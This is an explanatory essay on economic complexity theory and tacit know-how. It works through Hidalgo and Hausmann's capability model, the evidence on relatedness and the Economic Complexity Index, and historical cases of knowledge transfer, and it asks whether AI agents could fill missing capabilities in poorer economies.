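# AI Agents and the Missing Know-How That Slows Economic Diffusion

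## Know-how, capabilities and why they spread slowly

Economic complexity is a school of development economics that traces the gap between rich and poor countries to differences in what their people and organisations know how to do. Ricardo Hausmann, an economist at Harvard, and César Hidalgo, a physicist who works on collective learning, developed it from the mid-2000s, mostly using data on what countries export. Its basic unit is the capability, meaning anything specific that an activity needs and a place may lack. Chacua and Hartog (2026) count skills, machinery, institutions, forms of organisation and shared norms as capabilities in *Complexity*, a short overview of the field. Many capabilities move slowly from place to place. The spread of AI agents, software systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, raises the question of whether some capabilities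 could now move much faster.

The school starts from a puzzle in Hausmann (2013). *Knowledge moves when people do* compares Brazil in 2010 with Britain in 1960. Brazil was more urban (84.3% against 78.4%) and had smaller families (1.8 children per woman against 2.7). Its workers had more schooling (7.2 years against six), and more of its potential workers held a university degree (5.2% against fewer than 2%). Brazil also had computers, mobile phones and the internet. Yet income per head was 140% higher in the Britain of 1960. Hausmann found the same pattern in four more pairs: Japan in 1960 was 80% richer per head than Colombia half a century later, France 42% richer than Tunisia, the Netherlands 250% richer than Turkey and Italy 470% richer than Indonesia.

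Hausmann's comparison uses only five pairs, which he picked himself, so it is not a test. It measures schooling in years, which do not show how much pupils learned, and it gives no figures for the buildings and machines behind each worker, which an older tradition in growth economics would look at first. Differences in national institutions, such as courts and property law, could also explain the productivity gaps. Hausmann has a partial answer from Mexico, where the state of Nuevo León is more productive than South Korea while the state of Guerrero, under the same federal government, is at about the level of Honduras. The pairs do show that schooling, city life and access to newer inventions are not enough to make a country productive. Hausmann attributes the shortfall to tacit knowledge.

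### Tools, codes and know-how

Hausmann divides technology into tools, codes and know-how. *The new paradigm of economic complexity* (Balland, Broekel and colleagues, 2022), a survey he co-wrote, defines tools as knowledge embodied in objects and materials, and codes as knowledge in symbols, such as books, formulas, algorithms and manuals. In this account, know-how exists only in brains. The survey's example is driving to work, which requires a car, a road layout with its rules, and a person who can drive. No amount of the first two makes up for the lack of the third. Economists call this complementarity, meaning that one input is worth more, or is only worth something, when the others are present.

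Tools can be shipped and codes cost almost nothing to send, but know-how is harder to pass on because the person who has it usually cannot say what it consists of. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic statement of this in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he said that he knew how to ride a bicycle but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance on it. His later book *The Tacit Dimension* contains the line that economists now repeat, "we can know more than we can tell," as quoted by the publisher Stripe Press. Similarly, a beginner at tennis can memorize a coach's description of a backhand, down to the angle of the wrist, and still hit the ball into the net, because the stroke is learned through repetition and correction.

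Knowledge can be tacit for different reasons, according to a classification by the sociologist Harry Collins described on the blog Commoncog. *Somatic* tacit knowledge, such as how to hit a backhand, is tied to the human body. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could explain but do not, because they have never worked out how or would rather keep it to themselves. *Collective* tacit knowledge is embedded in a social environment. Relational knowledge can be written down if somebody takes the trouble, so the border between tacit and codified knowledge depends partly on effort and incentives. The other two kinds are harder to codify.

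Readers must already understand a good deal to use codified knowledge. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economic theory paper, stresses that written instructions usually take tacit knowledge to interpret and adapt to real conditions, and that no set of instructions is ever complete. A steel manual is most useful to people who have worked in a steel mill. Economists use the term absorptive capacity for the prior knowledge a firm or place needs to use new knowledge from outside. The paper also describes how people acquire tacit knowledge by working beside someone more experienced, learning as they contribute to output.

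If people learn a trade by doing it, they can only learn trades that somebody nearby already practises. Hausmann asks how anyone learns a job that does not yet exist in their economy. *The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), the school's main reference work, describes the same circular problem, in which an industry cannot start without the knowledge it needs, and nobody has reason to acquire that knowledge where the industry is absent.

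Know-how can also disappear. Venice moved its glassmakers to the islands of Murano in 1291, and the craft continued there for five centuries. Napoleon took Venice in 1797 and dismantled the guilds. Within a generation, Stripe Press recounts, the industry had collapsed and nobody could easily revive it. In an interview with Thought Economics, Hidalgo gave estimates that know-how is forgotten at a rate of 3% to 6% a month, which compounds to a loss of roughly 30% to 50% over a year unless new learning offsets it. He contrasted Europe's preservation of old buildings with the Ise temple in Japan, which experienced builders and apprentices rebuild every twenty years, preserving the ability to build it.

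### The personbyte

Hidalgo calls the amount of know-how one person can carry a personbyte. *Cesar Hidalgo on personbytes and knowledge networks* (Zuckerman, 2011), an early account of the idea, reports a talk in which Hidalgo asked the audience whether, with a bad dental infection, they would rather have a good article on root canal surgery or a dentist. The dentist, in turn, depends on people who know the metallurgy of dental tools and on others who can build an X-ray machine. The personbyte is a reasoning aid, and nobody has measured one. The argument relies on there being a limit to what one person can learn, which exists because a working life is short and practice takes time.

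Because one person can know only so much, a society can know more only if its members know different things. Hausmann and colleagues observe that an American undergraduate degree has taken four years for some four centuries, while knowledge has grown enormously. Universities responded by splitting degrees into narrower ones. The US government listed 840 occupations in 2010, and a finer list would reach the tens of thousands. An Arctic hunter-gatherer may well know more about staying alive than an accountant does, but the hunter already knows most of what their community knows, while the accountant's society knows vastly more than any one member.

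When knowledge is divided among people, someone has to put the pieces back together. A product that needs 100 personbytes takes an organisation of at least 100 people with different knowledge, or a network of organisations that adds up to the same. Even a shirt needs people who can design, cut, sew, brand and distribute it, raise the money and hire the staff. The factory can import its cloth, and with it the knowledge of looms and thread that went into making it, but it cannot import the electricity supply, the water treatment or the bus that brings the workers in. Hausmann and colleagues treat these as bundles of knowledge that other organisations maintain and that have to be available locally. Firms also have a limit, which Hidalgo calls the "firmbyte". According to the CFA Institute's review of his book *Why Information Grows*, this is the point past which a firm does better to work with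 another firm than to develop everything itself.

Some know-how belongs to no individual. *Digging into Data* (White and Cheston 2024), a set of teaching slides from Harvard's Growth Lab, defines collective know-how as the ability to do things that only teams can do. Hidalgo cites laboratory experiments showing that knowledge lies partly in the connections between people. An expert who emigrates alone may therefore bring less know-how than they seemed to have at home. When John Hughes set up ironmaking at what is now Donetsk, he took about 100 people and seven ships of equipment with him.

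### Letters and words

Hidalgo (2022) argues in *Knowledge is non-fungible* that knowledge comes in different kinds that cannot substitute for one another. If a surgeon and a pianist swapped jobs, for example, both the operation and the concert would fail. If so, tacitness alone does not explain slow diffusion, because a place needs the right kinds of knowledge as well as a way to transfer them. Different kinds of knowledge can also complement each other, as when a pianist and a guitarist start a band.

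The school's favourite analogy for this is the board game Scrabble, with capabilities as letters and products as words. In Hausmann and colleagues' version, a player who holds A, C and R can write CAR or ARC, and a country with three capabilities can make only the products that need no others. Hidalgo uses words to show why it matters that knowledge is not fungible. A country that can write LOG is one letter away from GOAL and four letters away from CAMP, although both are four-letter words, so two countries with equal amounts of knowledge can face quite different futures. If knowledge were fungible, only the number of letters would count. DOG, BET and LOG would be the same product, and every country would develop along a single line from three-letter goods to four-letter goods.

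The analogy also explains why places that already know a lot have an advantage. White and Cheston count one word for a player with one letter, four words with three letters, nine with four, and 595 with ten. The fourth letter adds five words, while the next six add 586, or about 98 each. The exact numbers depend on which letters one picks, and words are only a rough model of an economy, but the general point holds. A new capability is worth more to a place that has many others to combine it with, so the places that need it most gain the least from it.

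Knowledge is non-fungible, meaning one piece can't stand in for another, and this slows diffusion even where nothing is tacit. Hidalgo notes that a patient's chart and a sheet of music are both written documents, yet swapping them is as useless as swapping the surgeon and the pianist. He argues that missing a few pieces can be enough to ruin a transfer between two places. As an illustration that is not Hidalgo's, suppose a factory needs fifty things that are all easy to copy or order, such as drawings, test procedures, permits and supply contracts. If each has a 95% chance of being in place, independently of the others, the chance that all fifty are in place is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%.

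Non-fungibility slows the spread of know-how only by multiplying other frictions, a limit that Hidalgo's chapter does not spell out. If every piece of know-how moved with certainty and at no cost, a country could bring in all the pieces it lacked, and non-fungibility would slow nothing. In the school's account, tacitness is the largest of these frictions, and distance, cost and bad government are others. A technology that removed the friction on most pieces but left it on a handful would help less than one might expect from the share of pieces it covered.

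Economists who study economic complexity infer a country's capabilities from the products it exports. From this they derive relatedness, which measures how close a new activity is to what a place already does, and the Economic Complexity Index, which scores a place's stock of capabilities. In the 2024 ranking that Chacua and Hartog reproduce, Japan comes first and Chad last of 146 economies.

### Where an AI agent fits

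An AI agent does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. Its underlying model is a code in Hausmann's sense, because it is a large file of numbers that an engineer can copy exactly. Users in Chad and Japan can reach the same model over a network. But unlike a manual, an agent can do the work itself. By late 2026 agents write and test software, search and compare documents, analyse data and operate other programs, working for long stretches between instructions. Employers used to need trained people for much of this work, and some of it draws on skill that those people could not have written down.

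Developers did not write this know-how down either. A model acquires its skills from examples and feedback, and the people who train it cannot list the rules it follows. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (2026), a paper on how organisations create knowledge, calls this "tacit machine knowledge", which is as hard to articulate as human tacit knowledge but still moves into and out of machines. Balland and colleagues, who belong to Hausmann's school, had already noted in a footnote to their definition of know-how that AI was embedding in tools and codes some know-how that people had thought uniquely human.

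An agent might be able to stand in for letters that a country lacks. If so, know-how would for the first time travel at roughly the cost of a code. Hausmann and colleagues assume that Scrabble players have plenty of copies of every letter they hold. This is a simplification for surgeons, who can be in only one operating theatre at a time, but it is close to literally true for software, as long as there is computing power to run the copies. This comparison is an inference from their model. Alternatively, an agent may be one more letter, valuable in places that already have the engineers, suppliers, power and customers to combine it with, and worth little elsewhere. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) combines both possibilities, stating that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided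 that governments close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions.

The answer matters for two kinds of growth, catch-up and explosive. Catch-up growth comes from adopting methods already used in frontier economies, the ones that use the most productive methods known. Proenca (2026) argues in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* that if AI speeds up growth in rich countries, faster catch-up in poor ones becomes crucial, because hundreds of millions of people would otherwise fall behind. Explosive growth means world output rising by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 3% a year the world economy doubles in a little over 23 years, and at 30% it doubles in about two years and eight months.

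Catch-up growth requires moving existing know-how to new places. Explosive growth also requires new know-how, because frontier economies produce a large share of world output and have nobody ahead of them to copy. Agents might be good at bringing known methods to Guerrero or Chad but unable to supply methods that no country has yet, or the reverse might be true.

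## How one missing capability can block a whole industry

Whether AI agents can make up for a country's missing know-how depends on how the gaps combine. If an industry needs ten capabilities and a country lacks one, the country might lose a tenth of the industry's potential output, or it might lose the whole industry. Economists of the complexity school expect something closer to total loss. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) gives a formula that also allows for partial losses.

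### Output as a product of probabilities

In their model an economy *c*, such as a country or a city, may carry out an activity *p*, such as making shirts. Each capability *b* comes with two probabilities. The chance that the economy has the capability is *r*, and the chance that the activity requires it is *q*. Output is then

$$Y_{cp} = A \prod_{b=1}^{N_b} \left(1 - q_{p,b}(1 - r_{c,b})\right)$$

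*Y* is the output of economy *c* in activity *p*, *A* is a scaling constant, and *N* with the subscript *b* is the number of capabilities. The large Π means multiplying the brackets for all the capabilities together. Inside each bracket, *q*(1 − *r*) is the chance that the activity needs a capability the economy lacks, so the whole bracket is the chance that the economy has the capability or the activity doesn't need it. Output reaches its maximum, *A*, only when the economy has every capability the activity requires.

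Hidalgo and Stojkoski count infrastructure as a capability but deliberately leave out ordinary labour and physical capital, to see how far capabilities alone can explain the pattern of specialisation. Their analysis therefore does not rule out the possibility that poor countries mainly lack machines and money.

The formula generalises an older one. If every activity is certain to need every capability (*q* = 1), and an economy has the same *r* for each, output equals *A* times *r* to the power of *N*. Michael Kremer published this in 1993 as the O-ring theory of economic development, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. He treated production as a series of tasks, any one of which can spoil the product. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, had used the same multiplication in 1957 to explain why some researchers are much more productive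 than others. Hidalgo and Stojkoski call the older formula the Kremer-Shockley model.

When success rates multiply across tasks, small differences in reliability become large differences in output if there are many tasks. If one economy gets each task right 90% of the time and another 70%, their outputs for a two-task product are 0.81 and 0.49 of the maximum, so the first produces about two-thirds more. With ten tasks the outputs are 0.349 and 0.028, and the first produces about twelve times as much. The more reliable economy has its greatest advantage in products with many steps, and in the model it specialises in them.

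### Ten capabilities, four of them weak

The next example applies the formula to outside help, which Hidalgo and Stojkoski do not do. A product is certain to need ten capabilities, so *q* is 1 throughout and each bracket equals *r*. A country has six of the capabilities at 0.9 and the other four at 0.3. Its average is 0.66, but its output is only 0.9⁶ × 0.3⁴, or 0.0043 of the maximum. An outside source, such as a foreign company, a group of returning emigrants or a set of AI agents, then raises the weak capabilities to 0.9, one at a time.

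| Weak capabilities raised to 0.9 | Output as a share of the maximum | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0043 | |
| One | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Two | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Three | 0.116 | 0.077 |
| Four | 0.349 | 0.232 |

Raising three of the four weak capabilities increases output 27-fold, to 0.116. Raising the fourth triples it, to 0.349. But if the fourth had started at zero instead of 0.3, the country would have produced nothing, even after the other three improved.

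An optimist about AI agents can point to the 27-fold rise in output. It came from an outside source that covered only three of the four gaps and was no better at them than the country already was at its six strong capabilities. Closing those three gaps also made the fourth more worth closing. Fixing the fourth capability alone would have added 0.009 to output at the start, but it adds 0.232 after the other three improvements. If the fourth capability is a port, a government that had no reason to build one for an industry that barely existed may now have a reason.

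The same table also supports a sceptical view. Output after three improvements is a third of what it would be after four. Even if agents supplied nine capabilities perfectly, output could not exceed 0.3 while the tenth stayed at 0.3. The gain also depends heavily on which capabilities agents improve. If they raised the six strong ones from 0.9 to 1 and left the weak ones alone, output would rise from 0.0043 to 0.0081, still less than 1% of the maximum. If any required capability is at zero, output stays at zero however much agents improve the others.

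So the two sides could accept the formula and still disagree, because they have different beliefs about which capabilities agents can reach and how weak the others are. They may also disagree about *q*, the probability that the product needs each capability. The example assumes the harshest case, in which every capability is indispensable. If *q* were 0.5, the same country would start at 0.131 of the maximum instead of 0.0043, and a capability at zero would halve output instead of eliminating it. Some requirements are probably like this. For example, a restaurant can open where card payments often fail, although a semiconductor plant cannot run without reliable power.

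### When one capability can stand in for another

The formula assumes that nothing can replace a missing capability. Hidalgo and Stojkoski say so in a footnote, where they also give a version without the assumption:

$$Y_{cp} = A_{cp} \prod_{b=1}^{N_b} \left(1 - q_{p,b}\Big(1 - r_{c,b} - \sum_{b' \neq b} S_{bb'}\, r_{c,b'}\Big)\right)$$

The new element is *S*, a matrix, or table of numbers, with a row and a column for each capability. Each entry measures how far one capability can replace another. An entry of 0 means having capability *b′* does nothing to make up for lacking *b*, and an entry of 1 means it is as good as having *b*. When every entry is 0, the footnote's formula becomes the original one.

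The footnote does not mention AI, but a natural way to add agents is to treat access to them as an eleventh capability, which no product requires directly (*q* = 0) but which can replace some of the other ten. Suppose a country has nine capabilities at 0.9 and lacks the tenth entirely, so it produces nothing. It has access to agents with probability 0.9, and an agent can do half of what the missing skill would do, so the entry in *S* is 0.5. The missing capability now counts as 0.45, and output rises from zero to 0.174. With an entry of 1, output would reach 0.349, the same as if the country had the tenth capability at 0.9, and with an entry of 0 it would stay at zero.

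The agent's part of *S* would have a different entry for each capability. It might be high for bookkeeping or export paperwork, lower for diagnosing a fault in a machine that someone else has to repair, and zero for a water supply. Disagreements about whether agents can supply missing know-how are largely about these numbers.

The footnote's simplified formula can overstate how much an agent helps. It multiplies each entry in *S* by the country's access to agents, so unreliable power or internet connections would reduce the agent's help with everything. But the entries themselves are the same for every country, whereas an agent can probably replace more of an engineer's skill where another engineer is around to check its work. Economists would call this a difference in absorptive capacity, and a modeller would have to let *S* vary by country to include it.

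### Reading capabilities from exports

Nobody has a list of the world's capabilities or values of *r* and *q* for them, so the complexity school works backwards from exports. It starts with revealed comparative advantage, which Bela Balassa proposed in 1965. This ratio divides a product's share of a country's exports by its share of world exports. If coffee makes up 10% of a country's exports and 1% of the world's, the ratio is 10. Using shares removes the effect of size, so India, which exports more pharmaceuticals than Denmark, doesn't get a higher ratio just for being a much larger country. Researchers usually count a country as specialised in a product if the ratio is at least 1, and ignore lower ratios.

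They then look for products in which the same countries tend to specialise. The usual measure, proximity, is the number of countries that specialise in both products divided by the number that specialise in the more common one. If 20 countries specialise in shirts, 25 in trousers and 15 in both, the proximity is 15/25, or 0.6. They reason that countries export two goods together because the goods need similar capabilities.

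In a 2007 *Science* paper, Hidalgo, Hausmann and two colleagues introduced the product space, a network that links products with high proximity. Chacua and Hartog describe a dense core of complex goods, such as machinery and chemicals, and a sparse edge of raw materials. A country that exports machinery has many more neighbouring products to move into than one that exports ore.

A country's relatedness to a product is roughly the share of the product's neighbours in which the country already specialises, with closer neighbours counting for more. The Chinese company BYD is an example of a related move. It started out making batteries and thirty years later overtook Tesla as the largest maker of electric vehicles.

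The method can mislead because two goods can appear together for reasons unrelated to know-how. Li and Neffke (2022), in *Evaluating the principle of relatedness*, give the example of ski resorts and hydroelectric plants. Both need mountains, so they appear in the same regions, but no company runs both, because running one doesn't help it run the other.

Li and Neffke tested how well shared skills explain which industries appear together, using data on American business establishments and the occupations each industry employs. Pairs of industries that were one standard deviation more alike in their occupations appeared together about seven times as often in the same establishment and more than twice as often in the same firm, but only 4% more often in the same city and 11% more often in the same country. Supply links between industries explained little at any level. The original product space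 uses country data, and at that level the link to shared skills is weak. Industries in the same country may still share other capabilities, such as courts or ports, that occupation data do not cover.

### How well relatedness predicts new industries

Li and Neffke also ran the largest test of relatedness as a forecasting tool. Using data on 415 industries in 927 American cities in 2011 and 2019, they tried 32,480 ways of calculating relatedness, including the one from the 2007 paper. They fitted each version on part of the data and scored it on the rest using R², the share of the variation that the forecast accounts for.

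About 88% of the versions of the relatedness measure beat a typical benchmark built on random links between industries at predicting an industry's size in a city, and 78% did so at predicting its growth. The size of the improvement is less impressive. A forecast that used only the overall size of the city and of the industry had an R² of 0.666 for industry size. Adding relatedness calculated from countries, as in the 2007 paper, raised this to 0.685. Calculating it from cities raised it to 0.704, and the best version reached 0.770.

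The scores for growth were about a tenth as high. The forecast without relatedness had an R² of 0.060, the 2007 version had 0.062 and the best version had 0.076. The scores are low partly because the business register that Li and Neffke used does not update all its entries at the same time, which makes measured growth noisy. American cities also share a legal system, a currency and a road network, so they differ less in their capabilities than countries do, which limits how much relatedness can predict. Even so, forecasts this weak cannot reliably show which industry will come next.

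To see what this means for a city government, Li and Neffke looked for growth spurts, in which an industry went from under a quarter of its expected share of local employment to above that share in eight years. On average, 2.68% of city-industry pairs had one. Among the industries that looked much too small for their city based on relatedness, and so seemed most promising, the figure was 3.36%. Industries that looked too large for their city hardly ever had a spurt, partly because an industry had to start out small to qualify.

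The capability model offers one explanation for such a weak result, and Li and Neffke suggest something similar. Relatedness is an average over a product's neighbours. A city with nine of the ten capabilities an industry needs will have most of the neighbouring industries, so its relatedness will be high, but the industry will still be absent because the tenth capability is missing. Li and Neffke argue that an industry that fits its city so well and has still not grown probably faces some hurdle that the data do not contain. They recommend using relatedness to find such cases and then asking what is in the way.

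This explanation makes the theory too hard to disprove, because an unobserved missing capability can excuse any failed forecast. Two other results in the paper are harder to reconcile with the theory. First, relatedness also worked for mining and fishing, for public services, and for shops and restaurants, where natural resources, government decisions or the number of customers ought to matter more than local know-how, so it must be picking up other causes besides capabilities. Second, when Li and Neffke separated the number of related industries in a city from their combined size, only size had a consistent positive link with employment and growth. The Scrabble analogy implies that a place gains from having a greater variety of letters, but the American data fit better with a gain from having a large pool of similar activity, whatever its variety.

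A recent test on countries is more favourable. Ledebur, Bartuska and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of the EV Industry*, studied twelve products specific to electric vehicles and examined which countries without export strength in a product in 2012 had gained it by 2023. They measured how close each product was to a country's existing strengths, counting both direct links and indirect routes through the product space. Countries one standard deviation closer to a product had 52% higher odds of gaining strength in it, equivalent to a chance of about 14% instead of 10%. The estimate controls for how much the country exported at the start and how many products it was already competitive in.

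Ledebur and colleagues also tried two simpler measures that count only a product's direct neighbours, which is closer to how most researchers calculate relatedness. Neither was significantly linked to new strengths in electric-vehicle products. These two and the paper's main measure all worked less well for simple products than for complex ones. Since poor countries mostly start with simple products, relatedness may be least informative about the moves open to them.

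### The Economic Complexity Index

Relatedness concerns one product at a time. The Economic Complexity Index is a single score for the whole economy, which Hidalgo and Hausmann introduced in 2009. It rests on two averages:

$$ECI_c = \frac{1}{M_c}\sum_{p} M_{cp}\, PCI_p \qquad PCI_p = \frac{1}{M_p}\sum_{c} M_{cp}\, ECI_c$$

*M* with both subscripts is 1 if country *c* specialises in product *p* and 0 otherwise. With one subscript, it is the number of products a country specialises in or the number of countries that specialise in a product. PCI is the Product Complexity Index. A country's score is the average score of the products it specialises in, and a product's score is the average score of the countries that specialise in it.

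The calculation is circular, so it runs in rounds. It starts with the number of products each country exports and the number of countries that export each product. It then repeatedly replaces each country's score with the average score of its exports, and each product's score with the average score of its exporters. Averaging pulls the scores together, and one solution of the equations gives every country the same score. The index therefore uses the differences that fade most slowly, which mathematicians call the second eigenvector. Later rounds correct misleading early scores. For example, a mineral may look hard to produce because few countries export it, but its score falls if those countries export little else.

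Photographic plates and film rank first among the 1,229 products scored for 2024, and cocoa beans rank last, three places below crude oil.

Chacua and Hartog write that the index predicts economic growth, often better than schooling or the quality of institutions does, though they give no effect sizes. In their examples, China, Vietnam and Poland had far higher scores in the early 2000s than other countries at their level of income, and all three went on to grow quickly. Several resource-rich countries had low scores for their level of income, and their incomes fell. These examples were chosen with hindsight, but they fit the capability model, in which each level of capability implies a certain wage and lower wages tend to rise towards it.

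Hidalgo and Stojkoski tested whether the index measures capabilities by simulating economies whose capabilities they knew. They gave 100 economies different chances of having each of ten capabilities, worked out what each economy would produce across 1,000 activities, and calculated the index from the results. The index ranked the economies in exactly the right order. A plain count of specialisations did not, because the most capable economies concentrate on demanding products and so have somewhat fewer specialisations. When the researchers added random noise to the capabilities, the index still worked at 60% noise but broke down at around 65%.

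So the index works as long as an economy strong in one capability tends to be strong in others. Hidalgo and Stojkoski do not make the connection to AI agents, but agents that gave poor countries some capabilities and not others would weaken that pattern, and the index might then become a worse guide to what those countries can do. A capability that agents supplied in full to every country would drop out of the formula, since its bracket would always equal 1.

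A simulation can show that the index would work if the world were like the model, but not that it is. McNerney, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the short-term and long-term dynamics of economic structural change*, derived almost the same index without assuming anything about complexity. They observed that countries drift from year to year into products related to the ones they already make, and worked out what this implies over decades. One slow change is that countries become competitive in more products. Another is a shift in the mix, broadly from farm goods to manufactures, and a country's position along that shift is nearly identical to its complexity score.

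They then checked this against the exports of 249 countries and regions from 1962 to 2018. Among countries with the same average ability across products, income per head rose from about $1,500 at the low end of the shift (−0.5 on their scale) to about $30,000 at the high end (+0.5). Once the mix was held fixed, average ability was only weakly linked to income. On this account, the index summarizes well how far a country has moved along a familiar path of development, and it need not contain any information about hidden know-how.

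McNerney and colleagues think that this reading would explain some odd rankings. Oil production ranks near the bottom, although it takes geologists, several kinds of engineer and a great deal of logistics, while pottery and works of art rank near the top. These rankings are hard to explain if the index measures difficulty, but they make sense if countries find it hard to move away from oil and sell art once they are rich. McNerney and colleagues do not rule out that the index also measures difficulty, and since Hidalgo and Stojkoski can derive it from capabilities, the formula cannot settle the question.

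Regional data also provide evidence against the capability reading. A product should need the same capabilities wherever people make it, so its complexity should not depend on which place's data researchers use. Du and Zaccaria (2026), in *Economic complexity at subnational level*, calculated product complexity from regional data for Brazil, China and Italy and found no correlation with the values from world trade. Across Brazilian states, the index even had a negative correlation with income per head, because the states with the most varied exports are not the richest. Du and Zaccaria conclude that researchers should not calculate these measures from regional data. The worldwide values were more reliable and agreed with a separate measure based on the jobs in each industry.

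The question about agents depends mostly on whether capabilities really multiply, so that having none of one cancels out the rest. The success of the index is weak evidence that they do. Hidalgo and Stojkoski tried it on other production functions, which are formulas that turn inputs into output. It failed on the Cobb-Douglas function, the textbook standard, because there every country comes out equally specialised in everything. It worked on a function with a hard bottleneck, in which output falls to zero as the scarce input runs out. But it also worked on one with a built-in minimum, in which a country with almost none of the input still produces something. That last function is not a realistic description of the economy, because it has capable countries specialising in the easier products, the reverse of what happens in world trade. Still, it shows that the index can work even when a single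 gap does not stop production. Finding out whether a single gap does stop production requires looking at places that received some of the capabilities they lacked but not the others.

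## How know-how has moved between places so far

People have tried for centuries to move industries from one place to another. Their successes and failures show which gaps in know-how stopped production and what filled those gaps, which is what an AI agent would have to replace.

For his doctorate, the sociologist Harry Collins studied one such gap in building the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A laboratory in Quebec had built the first one. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, he recalled that everyone who tried to copy it from written articles alone failed. Their devices looked like lasers but would not lase. The fault was that the lead between a large capacitor and the top electrode was too long. A long lead has too much inductance, which slows the surge of current. A circuit diagram shows that connection as a line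 and leaves out its length. Builders who had only the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, as anyone would, while those who had visited a working laser made a complicated metal frame to hold it close to the electrode.

The missing detail fits in a sentence, so somebody could have written it down. But a visitor could copy the frame without understanding its purpose, which may be why a visit worked and an article did not.

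Collins later studied a slower case. Russian physicists had measured how little energy a sapphire crystal loses as it vibrates, and laboratories in the West first repeated the measurement in the summer of 1999, some twenty years later (Collins 2001, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*). He attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge. In both cases the recipients already had trained physicists, equipment and money, so a lack of know-how can hold up a project when little else is missing, though two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

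### A cotton mill and a city of knowledge

Samuel Slater left England in 1789, aged 21, and set up cotton-spinning machinery in Rhode Island for a merchant named Moses Brown. Hidalgo's *The Infinite Alphabet* (2025), a book on how knowledge grows and spreads, tells his story and focuses on the people who learned from him. Hidalgo told Thought Economics that Brown profited from the mill but could not have built another if he had moved to California, whereas Slater's apprentices could have. In Hidalgo's view, the people who drove American industrialisation were mostly younger than Slater, just as the next generation of Americans took up the ideas of the chemists expelled from Germany.

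Hidalgo concedes that nobody knows what Slater would have achieved if he had stayed in Derby. Part of Slater's success came from taking his knowledge to a place where it earned more. He is also a famous success, and emigrants whose mills failed are harder to find in the histories.

Hidalgo cites Yachay, in Ecuador, as a failure. The government planned to build a "city of knowledge" on a remote site and have it excel in biotechnology, AI, robotics and aeronautics all at once. He describes the plan as spending a billion dollars on buildings and salaries. He thinks the government should have built on what Quito or Guayaquil already had, namely universities and the housing that researchers need.

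Remoteness alone cannot explain Yachay's failure, because Donetsk also began on empty land. John Hughes took 100 people and seven ships there to make only pig iron, one of the simplest products of an ironworks. Hidalgo reckons that Yachay would have needed 300 ships for everything it planned. He also points to Wernher von Braun, the German rocket engineer, whom the United States brought over with his whole team.

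Hidalgo gives no figures for what Yachay achieved, and he made his diagnosis after the event. He also criticises the project's financing and says its advisers had little reason to voice doubts. Either problem could make a project fail even with the right people. A study of European research projects by Uhlbach and colleagues supports him more directly. According to Hidalgo's (2022) summary in *The Policy Implications of Economic Complexity*, public funding made the most difference to regions whose existing strengths were moderately related to a new technology. Regions with closely related strengths entered about as often without the money, and regions whose strengths were too distantly related failed even with it.

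### What returning refugees brought home

Economists have looked for Slater's effect in trade statistics. Bahar and Rapoport (2018), in *Migration, Knowledge Diffusion and the Comparative Advantage of Nations*, found that when immigration from countries that export a product rises by 10%, the host country becomes 2% more likely to start exporting that product within a decade, so a 10% chance would become 10.2%. The link was stronger for highly skilled migrants. Migration may not be the cause, since people also move to places where their industry is about to grow.

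The wars in Yugoslavia made a better test possible. About 700,000 people fled to Germany in the early 1990s. Most received only temporary permits, which Germany stopped renewing after the Dayton peace agreement of 1995, and by 2000 the majority had gone home. In *Let their knowledge flow* (2019), Bahar, Hauptmann and colleagues used German social security records to count, by industry, the roughly 20,000 Yugoslavs who had joined between 1991 and 1995 and left the workforce by 2000. They then compared exports of 786 products in 1988–1990 and 2005–2007 to see whether the countries of the former Yugoslavia had increased their exports more in the industries where these people had worked.

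The refugees might have chosen industries with good prospects at home. To account for this, the researchers used the quotas by which Germany assigned asylum seekers to its states, based on each state's population and tax revenue. A refugee sent to a state with many furniture factories, for example, was more likely to learn to make furniture, whatever the industry's prospects in Bosnia.

*Migration and Knowledge Diffusion*, the published version (Bahar, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2024), reports that industries with 10% more returnees exported 1% to 1.6% more. At that rate, doubling the number of returnees would raise an industry's exports by about 7% to 12%. The 2019 draft includes several checks on the result. These industries were not already growing faster before the war. The number of returnees in an industry did not predict the exports of Poland, Romania or South Korea, which had sold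 a similar mix of goods. The effect also grew over time, as expected if returnees taught others.

The German records show only that someone stopped working in Germany, so some of the "returnees" may have moved to a third country or into informal work, which would make the estimate too low. A bigger limitation is that the records don't cover what people did once they were home. The only evidence on that is individual stories, such as that of Suad Bešlić, a Bosnian soldier who arrived in Germany badly wounded in 1994. He studied car design there, became one of the top designers at a fire engine maker, and went home to found a company that exports fire engine parts. He trains his workers in both Bosnia and Germany.

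An older case suggests how far a small group can spread a skill. In 1979 Desh, a Bangladeshi company, sent 130 workers to Korea to work and train at the firm Daewoo for eight months. Trainees took what they had learned to other firms or started their own. Garments rose from 0.5% of Bangladesh's exports in 1980 to 28.3% in 1986. Cheap labour and rich countries' import quotas on Korean clothing also favoured Bangladesh, so the training does not explain the whole rise.

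### Inventors and business travellers

Inventors seem to have a larger effect, at least on patents. Bahar, Choudhury and Rapoport (2020), in *Migrant Inventors and the Technological Advantage of Nations*, followed 651 technologies in 95 countries from 1990 to 2010. Doubling the number of inventors from countries that specialised in a technology made the host country 25% to 60% more likely to gain an advantage in it within ten years, meaning that the technology made up a larger share of the country's patents than of the world's. For the average country, doubling meant only about 25 more inventors. That number is rough, because the data can count an inventor with two patents twice and miss one who filed none that year. To reduce the risk that inventors were moving to where their field was already taking off, the researchers used migration patterns from thirty years earlier to predict where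 they would settle.

In an earlier version of the paper, Bahar, Choudhury and Rapoport (2019) also report that migrants are more common among the inventors on a country's first patents in a technology than among those on its later ones. This fits Slater's story, in which a newcomer starts the work and local people carry it on.

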